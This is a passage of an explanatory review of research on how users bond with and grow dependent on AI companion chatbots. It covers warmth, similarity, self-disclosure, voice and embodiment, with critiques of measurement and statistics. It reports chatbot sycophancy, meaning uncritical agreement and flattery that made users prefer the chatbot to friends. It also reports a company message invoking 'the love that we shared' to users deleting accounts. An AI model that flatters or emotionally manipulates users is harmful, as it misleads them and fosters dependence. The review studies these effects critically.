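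Attachment theory defines attachment more strictly than everyday speech, where it means any strong fondness. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) lists the four functions that a stable bond must have to qualify. The person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, turns to it as a safe haven in distress, uses it as a secure base for exploring the world, and is distressed by separation. A viewer who misses a newsreader on vacation has a parasocial relationship, but probably wouldn't turn to the newsreader after a frightening diagnosis.

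Attachment and emotional dependence both involve distress at separation, so asking whether someone misses the chatbot can't distinguish between them. Asking about the rest of the person's life might, because someone with a secure base explores further away from it. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, reports that excessive reliance in a dependent relationship between people can involve compulsive behaviour and displace other sources of support.

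Dependence need not be emotional. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that questionnaires built from the symptoms of behavioural addiction may confuse emotional with functional dependence. A programmer whose AI assistant goes down before a deadline may be anxious, irritable and desperate to have it back without being fond of it. The review also faults other questionnaires for measuring emotional closeness without including any indicators of dependence.

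Intention to keep using a chatbot can move in the opposite direction from dependence, since someone who is trying to quit may score low on intention and high on dependence. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes an analysis of online posts in which people felt anxious or upset when they tried to quit. Hours of use are no better as a measure of dependence. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that people with similar amounts of use may enjoy a chatbot casually or find it central to how they manage their emotions.

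### How overlapping questions inflate a correlation

Even a suitable outcome measure can mislead if its questions repeat the ones about attraction, as some did in the YouTube study. Malhotra and colleagues measured social attraction partly by asking whether customers would like "a friendly chat" with the assistant, and the parasocial relationship partly by asking whether they could have "a warm relationship" with it. Most people who agree with one will agree with the other, whether or not attraction leads to a bond. Similarly, Ki and colleagues tried to predict friendship with an assistant from intimacy, which they say forms when users "feel close and attached" to it. They defined friendship as confiding in the assistant and feeling supported by it, which makes it somewhat distinct from intimacy, but feeling close and attached is already most of being friends.

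A simple case shows how large the inflation can be. Suppose an outcome scale has four questions, three about the bond and one that really measures social attraction. Call the true correlation between attraction and the bond ρ, and suppose that every question measures its target perfectly and that the answers to each vary equally. The correlation between attraction and the total outcome score is then

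(3ρ + 1) / √(10 + 6ρ).

Each bond question adds ρ to the numerator, and the misplaced question adds 1 because it measures attraction itself. The denominator is the standard deviation of the total score. If attraction and the bond are unrelated, ρ is 0, but the researcher still finds a correlation of 1 / √10 = .32. If ρ is .30, the correlation is .55.

Random error in real answers reduces these figures. With three attraction questions, and every question correlating .8 with what it measures, the .32 falls to .26. Coefficients of about .30 are common in the media studies, so one misplaced question in four could produce most of a coefficient that size even when no relationship exists.

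People who develop new questionnaires look for correlations with related measures, which suggest that the questionnaire measures what they intended. *Measuring Machine Companionship* (2025) tested its scale against a measure of closeness, and its two companionship scores together accounted for about 45% of the variation in closeness. That supports the scale, but if a later study treated companionship as the cause and closeness as the effect, the same 45% would look like a discovery about how bonds form. The companionship scores accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in loneliness, which is about the user's life and shares little wording with questions about a chatbot. Companionship and loneliness may have little to do with each other, but it is hard to attribute such a low figure to overlapping questions.

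### Do users become attached or addicted?

Dolan's article discusses a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, in which the clinical psychologist Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues checked research on social robots and chatbots against strict psychological definitions. Problematic use, for example, meant losing control over the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities or continuing despite real harm. The review covered 12 studies, two of them preprints. People in these studies formed bonds that mattered to them, but the studies did not establish attachment in the psychological sense or a distinct behavioural addiction. Impram and colleagues also reject the idea of a single path from warm feelings to clinical disorder.

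In one of the 12, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Feeling supported is part of having a safe haven, but it doesn't show whether the students would be distressed without Replika or whether Replika helped them explore the world.

The records of the review's first literature search did not survive, so its authors reconstructed their set of studies, which they don't present as exhaustive. Twelve studies are also too few to support firm conclusions about both robots and software. Failing to establish attachment does not show that it is absent, and some of the researchers may not have asked about all four functions.

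Other researchers write about attachment to AI but often mean something weaker. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) defines it as a "one-way, non-reciprocal emotional bond", which is close to the definition of a parasocial relationship. *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism*, a study of university students, defines it as the emotional bond that develops through repeated interactions. The AI Attachment Scale was developed in five studies with 1,259 participants. According to the editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, it measures emotional closeness, use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI. Closeness includes comfort, which overlaps with a safe haven, but none of the three is obviously a secure base, so a high score on this scale would not contradict the review.

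Julian De Freitas disagrees with the review. According to the HBS AI Institute at Harvard, he argues that attachment theory is the right framework for AI companions because relationships with them draw on the psychological systems that govern how people express and receive care. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports some evidence of distress at separation, from a study in which some users grieved when an update changed their companion's personality. But viewers may also grieve when a news anchor retires, so grief alone doesn't distinguish attachment from a parasocial relationship. Evidence that users explore more of the world because they have a companion to return to would make a better case for attachment.

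The evidence for addiction comes from people who report harm. The UBC study compared posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. It found people who couldn't stop thinking about a chatbot and whose work, studies or relationships had suffered. One described chest pain when not chatting. The review's definition requires this kind of lost control and harm, so these reports are stronger evidence of addiction than reports of fondness. But people who post about being hooked are a selected group, and a post can't replace a clinical examination. The study can show that such cases occur, but not how common they are or whether the chatbot caused the trouble.

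Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose behavioural addiction as a framework for chatbot use, but their viewpoint article does not test the idea. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, question the concept of "ChatGPT addiction" because they see too little evidence of negative consequences or impairment. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, describes one study that defines addiction to generative AI as "excessive attachment" together with difficulty stopping. Under that definition, scales of attachment and addiction would correlate even if attachment never led to addiction.

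The predictions from television and YouTube are about parasocial relationships, so they can hold even if users are neither attached in the strict sense nor addicted. The distinction between the three matters more for judging harm. The editorial on irreplaceable AI suggests testing whether difficulty adapting to changes in one particular AI relationship predicts lasting distress or disruption among people who are equally attached and equally dependent on AI in general. The editorial presents this as a hypothesis, not an established syndrome.

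## Social attraction: warmth, similarity and agreement

If the findings on television and YouTube carry over to chatbots, features that make a persona likeable and similar to the user should increase attachment, probably more than a better voice or greater competence would. A maker can add such features by making the chatbot warmer or funnier, giving it the user's personality, having it agree with the user or talk about "itself", or letting users choose its character.

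Warmth, similarity and agreement often change together. *The geometry of yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how suppressing positive emotions inside a language model made it harsher but also less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they were right. The post cites another study in which training models to be warm made them more sycophantic and less accurate. An experiment that changes a chatbot's warmth will therefore usually also change how much it agrees with users.

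### Similarity to the user

People tend to befriend people who resemble them. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people also feel closer to chatbots that resemble them. One hundred people completed a personality questionnaire and then had two text chats with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In one chat the model imitated the participant's personality, and in the other it imitated the opposite, so a quiet, easygoing person would also meet a talkative, quarrelsome chatbot. Participants knew that both were AI. On average they felt closer to the chatbot that resembled them, by 0.57 standard deviations, and 64% of them individually felt closer to it.

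Participants may have liked the mirroring chatbot more because it was nicer, rather than because it was similar to them. It wrote much more positive messages than its opposite, probably because most participants had described themselves as fairly pleasant people. Two of the six statements in the closeness score were also about whether the chatbot seemed similar or different, so the score could rise even if similarity didn't make participants like the chatbot more.

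Castiello and colleagues also had 89 people talk to an anxious and a calm version of GPT-4. The more anxious people were, the closer they felt to the anxious version (a correlation of .30), which supports the idea that people are drawn to chatbots similar to themselves. But the average participant felt much closer to the calm version (0.61 against −0.20 on a scale from −2 to 2). Making a chatbot pleasant seems to make it likeable more reliably than making it resemble the user.

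### Agreement and flattery

A chatbot that agrees with its user seems similar to them and is pleasant company, and both could raise social attraction. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tried to separate agreement from a generally warm manner. They gave every version of GPT-4o the same instructions about tone and style and varied only how it responded to the user's views. A sycophantic version supported those views, a neutral version offered several perspectives, and a challenging version looked for flaws in the user's reasoning.

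In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal problem with the sycophantic or the neutral version. Those who used the sycophantic version reported more emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and more recognition of their strengths (0.73), but about as much useful information. In another, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice, so their preference looks like social attraction with little task attraction.

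Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 US adults, because a preference formed in a few minutes doesn't establish a bond. Some participants used no AI. The others had twelve conversations about questionable personal decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, people with the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people.

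This experiment measured people's inclination to ask a chatbot for advice instead of a friend. It did not measure attachment directly, but this inclination is close to one part of relationship importance, which is whether someone prefers the persona to their friends. Agreement seems to have a small effect on the inclination. Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of that effect, but the researchers randomised only the chatbot's behaviour, so something else might have made people both feel understood and want its advice.

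*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment with a similar result. An AI that fully affirmed users' opinions gained more of their trust and made them less willing to repair relationships with other people.

Sycophancy looks less attractive to people who read a chatbot's conversation with someone else. Rehani and colleagues, whose raters read such conversations, divided sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. The raters saw large differences between highly and less sycophantic chatbots in agreement (2.17 standard deviations) and obsequiousness (1.85), and a much smaller one in excitement (0.46). Yet excitement, unlike obsequiousness, was associated with higher social attraction. Flattery is probably easier to notice when someone else is receiving it.

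Users who notice sycophancy disagree about it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern in about 9.5% of the discussions of ChatGPT it examined. Some users feared that constant validation would encourage people to cut others off, while others valued it as emotional support during hard times. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) includes an account from someone who enjoyed "getting complimented endlessly". Such accounts show that praise can be part of the appeal, but they don't show how much of the dependence it caused.

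### Self-disclosure by the persona

When people confide in someone, they invite that person to confide in return, and the exchange brings them closer. A chatbot has no childhood or job to talk about, so its "self-disclosure" is usually invented, but it might still have the same effect.

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), students exchanged answers to a series of questions with a partner they believed to be another student. Half received answers that PaLM 2, an older Google model, had written in the role of fictional students. When the questions were personal, participants felt closer to the AI than to the human partners, by about a third of a standard deviation.

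The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, which the researchers used as a measure of self-disclosure. Participants felt closer to partners whose answers had more of these words (a correlation of .24). However, the study used only twelve sets of answers to the personal questions, six from people and six from the AI, so some other difference between them could explain the correlation. Participants who were told they were talking to an AI felt less close to their partner, but still grew closer during the conversation.

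More self-disclosure by a chatbot doesn't always increase intimacy. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026), 193 Korean students took part in a scripted counselling session with a chatbot called Cure. One version gave only facts, a second recounted a hurtful experience that someone had told it about in counselling, and a third presented the same experience as its own and described its pain. With a robotic profile picture, intimacy was 3.25 on a seven-point scale when Cure gave only facts, 4.21 when it told someone else's story, and 3.45 when it claimed the story as its own. With a photograph of a woman, intimacy was highest (4.11) when Cure claimed the story as its own.

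One explanation is that people expect machines not to feel, so a machine that claims deep feelings unsettles them. But the result is fragile, because each group had only about 30 students and Jang and colleagues removed 21 suspicious responses from the group in which intimacy with the robotic Cure peaked. They also had no version without a picture, so it is hard to know which pattern would apply to a text-only companion like Teddy.

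Companies may also time displays of emotion for their own benefit. *The AI Genie Phenomenon* describes a message that mentioned "the love that we shared" to users who were deleting their accounts.

### Humour and a choice of personality

Humour should make a chatbot better company and so increase social attraction. It was one of the behaviours Kirk and colleagues built into their warm chatbots, but they did not vary it separately, so their results can't show how much of the effect came from humour.

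Letting users choose a companion's personality should raise attraction because they can choose one they would like. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *The AI Amplifier Effect* how people set a companion's appearance, gender and traits to match an ideal partner. Wang, Pang and Hui (2025) point out in *'My Dataset of Love'* that people also shape a chatbot through ordinary conversation, which gives them a sense of agency in the relationship. But people who spend hours refining a persona may do so because they are already attached to it. That could be true of Vera and Teddy.

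Ibrahim and colleagues compared three chatbot styles and found that letting people choose a style doesn't protect them from sycophancy either. But the participants chose after only three exchanges with each version, and a month of use can change how much people enjoy a chatbot.

### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

The trial by Kirk and colleagues is the best test of warmth because it was long, large and randomised. Its method of changing a chatbot's manner was also unusually precise.

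A language model represents a conversation as long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers go with particular ways of speaking. Kirk and colleagues used about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a distant one, to find a steering vector. Adding this list of numbers to the model's own makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely.

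Adding the full vector to Llama-3.1-70B produced the warmest version (+1), and adding half produced a moderately warm one (+0.5). Ordinary Llama was the midpoint (0), and subtracting half or all of the vector produced two colder versions (−0.5 and −1). Users can talk a chatbot out of a written instruction to be warm, although using one would have been simpler. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions changed by about four points on a ten-point scale, while models steered with the vector changed by less than a quarter of a point.

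Warmth in this trial combined several traits, because the vector increased humour, displays of emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and interest in the user together. It also increased sycophancy from 36.9% to 88.6% on standard tests, over a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used.

Of the 2,028 UK adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation, about 400 with each version. Kirk and colleagues also randomised the conversation topic and whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. The table shows the difference between the two warm versions and the two cold ones, in points on scales from 0 to 100. Differences are averaged over the month unless noted otherwise.

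| What participants rated | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How likeable the chatbot was | +5.44 |
| How engaging it was | +7.40 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (separation distress) | +6.04 |
| Feeling connected to it and understood | +10.34 |
| Reliance on it | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future (end of the month) | +5.83 |
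| Seeing it as more like a friend than a tool | +14.48 |

All eight differences are statistically significant and in the predicted direction. The largest is on whether the persona could be a friend, the question closest to McCroskey and McCain's idea of social attraction. The average participant still saw the chatbot as more of a tool than a friend, but warmth clearly moved ratings toward friend.

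The effects on attachment are modest. Separation distress scores averaged somewhere in the 40s, so six points is a small part of the total, and even the cold versions must have left some people a little sad. The comparison is also with deliberately cold chatbots, so warming up an ordinary one would probably make less difference.

The warm chatbot versions improved users' mood slightly more than the cold ones after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, there was no detectable difference in users' emotional health, loneliness or social connection.

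Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions about a month later. Talking to a warm chatbot had made no detectable difference to their wish for AI companionship by then (+1.29 points, against +5.83 after a month of use). This fits the idea that a parasocial relationship needs repeated exposure, but it isn't conclusive because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to a month of use or a single session.

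The researchers also tried to measure attachment through behaviour. At the end, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and could either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra, yet 44% did it after a month of use. The odds were about half as high after a single session, which implies a rate of roughly 28%. But people also often said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, and the overall difference between warm and cold chatbots was not significant. The evidence that warmth creates attachment therefore comes mainly from people's reports of their feelings.

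### Why moderate warmth worked best

Likeability, separation distress and the wish for future companionship were all highest with the moderately warm version (+0.5) and lower with the warmest one. The average effects in the table don't show this because they combine the two versions.

The warmest chatbot was still coherent, so poor writing does not explain the drop. Kirk and colleagues compare the drop to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. Excessive emotion or claims of lived experience may put people off in the same way. That would fit the reaction to the robotic Cure when it claimed someone else's pain as its own. The study tested only five settings, so the true peak could be anywhere between ordinary Llama and the warmest version.

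Commercial models may be close to this peak. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model corresponded to a setting of +0.28. If the trend has continued, current models may be at or past the level that produces the most attachment.

### Liking falls while wanting grows

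Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but not always. A gambler may feel a strong urge to play the machines long after they have stopped being fun.

Kirk and colleagues found signs of a mild separation. In the first session, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, or only about three points over the month, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19 points per session. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people finding the cold chatbots more engaging over time.

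Meanwhile, separation distress rose by an average of 1.92 points a week. It rose faster with warmer chatbots, at about 2.5 points a week for the warmest and 1.3 for the coldest.

Kirk and colleagues fitted a trend in liking and a trend in separation distress for each participant. The two trends divide participants into four groups.

| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
|---|---|---|
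| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% whose liking fell while their distress rose showed what the researchers call signals of dependency formation. For every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more showed this pattern. This figure, called the number needed to harm, is one divided by the difference in risk, so the difference was about 4.3 percentage points. Combined with the published odds ratio of 1.28, it implies that about 25% of people with warm chatbots showed the pattern, compared with 21% of those with cold ones. For people who had emotional conversations with warm chatbots, compared with those who had political conversations with cold ones, the number needed to harm was 11, or roughly 27% against 18%.

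"Harm" is a strong word for this pattern. The grouping depends only on the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell from 90 to 89 while their distress rose from 2 to 5 would count as harmed without being emotionally dependent. The percentages are better evidence that warmth shifts people in a worrying direction than of how many people are harmed.

Some users describe wanting a chatbot without enjoying it. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, one participant reported, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI". In the study, dependence tended to appear after people had disclosed their problems and received support. That dependence could outlast the pleasure of the conversations, particularly for someone with nobody else to talk to.

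### Can liking explain the attachment?

The results at different levels of warmth fit the theory well. People liked the warmest version of the chatbot less than the moderately warm one and were also less attached to it, so attachment followed liking rather than warmth. If displays of emotion and personal interest created attachment directly, without making the chatbot more likeable, the warmest version should have produced the strongest bond. However, Kirk and colleagues do not report whether liking statistically accounted for the effect, and the warmest version may have scored lower on both measures for some other reason.

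The changes over time fit less well with a model in which liking strengthens attachment. With the warm chatbots, attachment grew while liking fell, which the model does not predict. Social attraction seems to help start the bond, but something else must be keeping it going.

A small change to the model might rescue it. Attachment could build up from past enjoyment, like savings from past income. If A is attachment, L is how much the person likes the current session, k is the share of that liking that turns into attachment, and f is the fraction of attachment that fades between sessions, then

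new A = (1 − f) × A + k × L.

Attachment grows whenever k × L is larger than f × A, even if L is falling. People enjoyed the warm chatbots more than the cold ones until the end of the month, so this version also predicts the faster rise in distress among their users. But it predicts that attachment will grow fastest early on, whereas most of the rise in distress in the trial came in the final week.

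That timing suggests a simpler explanation. The question was whether participants felt sad that their conversations were finished "this week". For the first three weeks the conversations would start again on Monday, but in the fourth week they were over for good. Attachment may have grown very little, and the prospect of losing the chatbot may have made people notice the attachment they already had. The bond was still stronger with the warm chatbots, but the rising scores are weaker evidence than they seem that it deepened as liking fell.

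The falling scores have a similar problem. The clearest decline was on a scale from "boring" to "engaging", which may mostly measure novelty. People can find an old friend less exciting than before without becoming less friendly with them. Whether participants saw the chatbot as a friend or a tool did not change significantly after the first week. By that measure, social attraction formed early and remained stable as engagement scores fell.

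The individual trends also show that liking and wanting are still connected. Among people whose liking rose, 77% also had rising distress, compared with 56% of those whose liking fell. If the two trends had been unrelated, about 28% of participants would have shown falling liking and rising distress, but only 23% did. So liking seems to matter to the bond after it has formed, even though many people became more attached as their liking fell.

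Feeling understood is another possible reason that attachment lasts. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a well-known model of intimacy in which closeness grows when someone's replies make a person feel understood, validated and cared for. Warmth had a larger effect on perceived understanding than on likeability, which is consistent with the model. But perceived understanding fell over the month in Kirk's trial, by an average of 1.70 points a week and faster with warmer chatbots, so it can't easily explain rising distress either.

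In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, by contrast, participants felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, and the rise was steepest with the sycophantic version. The topic of conversation is unlikely to fully explain the difference. Ibrahim's participants always discussed personal decisions, while half of Kirk's debated government policy, but feeling understood declined in all of Kirk's conditions. Another explanation may be that the effect of being agreed with fades more slowly than the effect of being charmed.

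An experiment that made a warm chatbot colder after a month could help show whether liking sustains attachment or mainly starts it. If liking sustains attachment, people should become less attached as they come to like the chatbot less. If liking mainly starts it, they would still miss a chatbot they no longer enjoyed. The existing trial supports the prediction that Vera would have become less attached to a colder Claude, but it does not show that making Teddy colder now would reduce her attachment to him.

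## Physical attraction: voice, face and body

The television and YouTube studies disagree about whether a good-looking persona creates a stronger bond. If the television result applies to companion chatbots, a more appealing face should do little to strengthen the bond, but if the YouTube result applies, looks could matter nearly as much as friendliness. The YouTube study's direct effect of looks is .21, and the total effect is .36 if looks also make a persona more likeable.

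A chatbot company could test this by showing different faces to different users while keeping the replies the same. But most features that change a chatbot's looks or voice also change something else.

### Pictures, voices and devices

The simplest feature is a still picture next to the conversation. An animated avatar adds movement, and *If I Can See You* (Chen, Zhan and Jin, 2026) mentions gaze, gesture and posture among the cues a visible body can give. Smiling and looking at the user also show warmth, so an avatar might raise social attraction even among people who don't find it good-looking. Some companion apps let users customise the avatar. That brings it closer to their taste, but the time they spend on it may also make the companion feel like theirs.

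A voice's expressiveness mainly conveys emotion, while its gender may affect whether someone can imagine the chatbot as a romantic partner. Chen and colleagues interviewed 17 people with close AI companions. All five who called the relationship romantic had a companion of the opposite gender, compared with six of the twelve who called it a close friendship. The sample is tiny and users can often choose their companion's gender, so this is better evidence of what people look for than of how a gendered voice affects them.

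Some companies now offer companions with more elaborate bodies. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) describes two examples. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began letting paying subscribers to its chatbot Grok talk to 3D animated characters. In January 2026 Razer, which makes gaming hardware, announced a companion that sits on the desk as a 5.5-inch 3D hologram.

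The companies presumably expect bodies to make these products more appealing, but the products' existence isn't evidence that looks create attachment. One man in Chen's study described his relationship with Ani, one of the Grok characters, as romantic. But Ani also has a voice and a personality, and he may have chosen Ani because he already wanted a romantic companion. Four of the five romantic relationships in the study were on services with a customisable visual persona, compared with half of the friendships, but people who already wanted romance may have been more likely to choose those services.

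According to Hamada and Gu, Buddhist temples in Japan have held memorial services since January 2015 for AIBO robot dogs that nobody can repair any more, and one head priest in Chiba has held them for nearly 900 of the dogs. These services are better evidence that people grow attached to objects they live with than that good looks matter, since the 1974 questionnaire's description "quite handsome" does not fit a robot dog.

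### Is a voice part of someone's looks?

The 1974 questionnaire doesn't cover voice, but attraction to a voice arguably counts as physical attraction. A voice comes from a body, and people find voices attractive, as the marriage proposals to *The Lonesome Gal* on the radio suggest.

However, the Lonesome Gal's listeners may have fallen for what she said. A voice can also make someone sound kind, which is closer to social attraction, or sure of the facts, which is closer to task attraction. Hamada and Gu say that people also treat a voice as a cue that their partner has a mind, which doesn't fit any of the three attractions. If people bond more strongly with a chatbot that has a more expressive voice, any of these could be the reason.

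Researchers could find out which kind of attraction voice belongs to by repeating McCroskey and McCain's factor analysis with added statements such as "Its voice is pleasant to listen to". People would rate many different chatbots, which would need faces as well as voices so that raters could judge their looks. If answers about the voice rise and fall with answers about looks, voice is part of physical attraction. If they rise and fall with answers to "I think it could be a friend of mine", a pleasant voice is mostly a sign of friendliness. Until someone does this, it seems safer to report voice ratings separately.

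### A month of talking or typing

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of voice run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for 28 days through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They crossed these modes with three types of conversation, making nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), analysed 31,857 conversations from the trial, or slightly more than one per person per day.

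Comparing text with the neutral voice comes closest to testing whether having a voice matters. Comparing the neutral voice with the engaging one mostly tests the effect of manner, so it concerns social attraction as much as physical attraction. Neither comparison tests whether a more beautiful voice creates a stronger bond than a plainer one.

Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of the assigned mode or conversation type on any of the four outcomes. People who typed tended to do somewhat worse than people who talked, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Even so, both the chatbot and the participants behaved differently from one condition to another.

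These results come from a revised version dated October 2025. The first version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, appeared in March 2025 and reported that voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage shrank among heavy users, particularly with the neutral voice. Anyone who cites the trial as evidence that voice protects people from dependence is relying on a finding the researchers no longer report.

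The evidence about heavy users is weaker than it looks. Fang's team assigned the voice at random, but participants decided how long to talk, and the voice may have influenced that decision. Heavy users of voice may therefore differ as people from heavy users of text, even though the groups were alike at the start. Hamada and Gu warn that researchers in their own field lose the comparability randomisation gave them when they adjust for something that happened after the random assignment.

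The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. Comparing two voices with text, and two conversation types with a third, on four outcomes makes 16 tests. If nothing had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level would be 1 − .95¹⁶, or about 56%. Either problem could produce a finding that disappears when the analysis changes, but neither necessarily explains why the results changed between versions.

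### How much the null result tells us

A trial can miss an effect that exists, so it matters how large an effect this one could have found. With equal groups, 327 people used each mode. The standard error of the difference between two such groups, which is roughly how far chance alone tends to move it, is

√(1/327 + 1/327) = .078 standard deviations.

Researchers usually call a difference significant when it is about twice its standard error, which here is about .15.

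The media studies predict how attachment should respond to physical attraction, but not how much a voice raises physical attraction. Suppose a voice raises it by half a standard deviation, a fairly large improvement. Multiplying that increase by each study's coefficient gives the expected rise in attachment, which can then be used to calculate the chance that the trial would detect it.

| Prediction | Expected rise in attachment (standard deviations) | Chance of a significant result |
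|---|---|---|
| Television: no effect | 0 | 5%, by accident |
| YouTube: direct effect only (.21) | .11 | 27% |
| YouTube: total effect (.36) | .18 | 63% |

The trial would probably have missed the direct effect alone, and it would have missed even the total effect more than a third of the time. If a voice raises physical attraction by a full standard deviation, the chances of detecting these effects rise to 77% for the direct effect and over 99% for the total effect. The researchers also adjusted for participants' scores at the start of the month, which improves all these chances somewhat. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large effect of voice, but it can't show whether the television or the YouTube results are the better guide.

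It also measured emotional dependence, so it could have missed a parasocial relationship that involved no distress at separation.

Voices have also changed since then. Hamada and Gu describe GPT-Live, released by OpenAI in July 2026, which can listen and speak at the same time and handle interruptions and the small noises people make to show they are following. These abilities make a conversation feel more natural but have little to do with whether the voice is attractive. Hamada and Gu cite the trial's null result as a reason to test separately whether a voice sounds more human and whether it changes how people think, feel or behave.

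### People who chose to use it more

Participants who voluntarily spent more time with the chatbot had consistently worse outcomes, whichever mode they used. The companion paper found the same in both the trial and data from ordinary ChatGPT use. Very heavy use, such as by the top tenth of users, was associated with signs of emotional dependence and less perceived socialising.

This is only a correlation, because the trial didn't randomise how much people used the chatbot. Longer use may create dependence, as the link from exposure to attachment in the original chain suggests. But people who depend on a chatbot will also use it more, and someone having a bad month may use it more and feel worse at the end. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign people to different amounts of use.

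If voice does harm by keeping people talking for longer, as the finding might suggest, the effect must be weak, at least for those voices over four weeks. In the random comparison, the voice and text groups did not differ significantly in dependence at the end of the month. If the voices had led to much longer use, and longer use had made people dependent, the voice groups would have ended up more dependent than the text group.

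### Experiments on looks

The MIT and OpenAI trial did not vary what the chatbot looked like. Hamada and Gu describe a similar limitation in studies of Replika. Those studies can show that people form strong bonds with the chatbot, but they "do not isolate the effect of presenting a body itself".

The counselling experiment by Jang and colleagues gave the chatbot Cure either a photograph of a woman or a robotic picture. The photograph produced more intimacy than the robotic picture when Cure claimed a painful experience as its own, but less when Cure told the same story about someone else.

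The groups were small, so that reversal could easily fail to appear in another sample. Also, only some of the pictures showed a human, so someone might feel closer to the woman because she looked human rather than attractive. To test physical attraction, an experimenter would have to compare a good-looking face with a plain one, keep the replies the same, and measure the bond after weeks of use.

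Hamada and Gu built Deskmate, a tool that makes experiments of this kind easier. It uses the sound from a commercial voice assistant, such as ChatGPT's voice mode, to animate a separate avatar. Researchers could show one group no avatar, another a motionless avatar, and a third an avatar whose mouth moves with the speech, while the same assistant talks to all three groups. They could also swap a plain avatar for a handsome one without changing the assistant. Hamada and Gu have not yet tested whether the avatar affects users.

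Even this experiment would not keep everything else constant. People may talk differently to a face, perhaps more warmly or about more personal things, and the assistant will then answer differently. The experiment would therefore measure the total effect of the avatar, including its effect on the conversation. That is what a company needs to know when deciding whether to add an avatar. Testing the theory requires finding out whether the face itself created the attachment, so Hamada and Gu suggest playing the same recorded speech to everyone. But a recording can't respond to the user, so it would turn the chatbot back into something like a television presenter.

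### What users expect from a body

Chen and colleagues studied what people who already have a close AI companion would want if it had a body. The 17 participants kept a photo diary for three weeks, recording everyday situations in which they talked to their companion or would have liked to. They imagined wearing glasses that could make it appear in the room. The researchers then used AI to add companions to the participants' photographs and interviewed them about the edited images.

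Chen's team concluded that giving the companion a body would be a "relational escalation" and not just a visual upgrade. A body would make the companion feel more present and emotionally available, but it could also increase emotional dependence and feel intrusive. Other people might notice and judge a relationship that had been private, so participants had to think about when the companion should be visible and what form it should take.

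These expectations come from people who had volunteered to talk about their companions and had not used the product. They can't show that a body would increase attachment, but they suggest that its effect may have little to do with beauty. If a companion that sits across the table feels more like company, a plain one might work almost as well as a handsome one, and the physical attraction statements would not measure the reason.

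The study also found a tension between "concreteness and imaginative openness". Users can imagine a text companion's appearance for themselves, and a visible body takes away some of that freedom. This matters for people whose companion has never had a body, because they may already have imagined one.

### Attachment to a companion nobody can see

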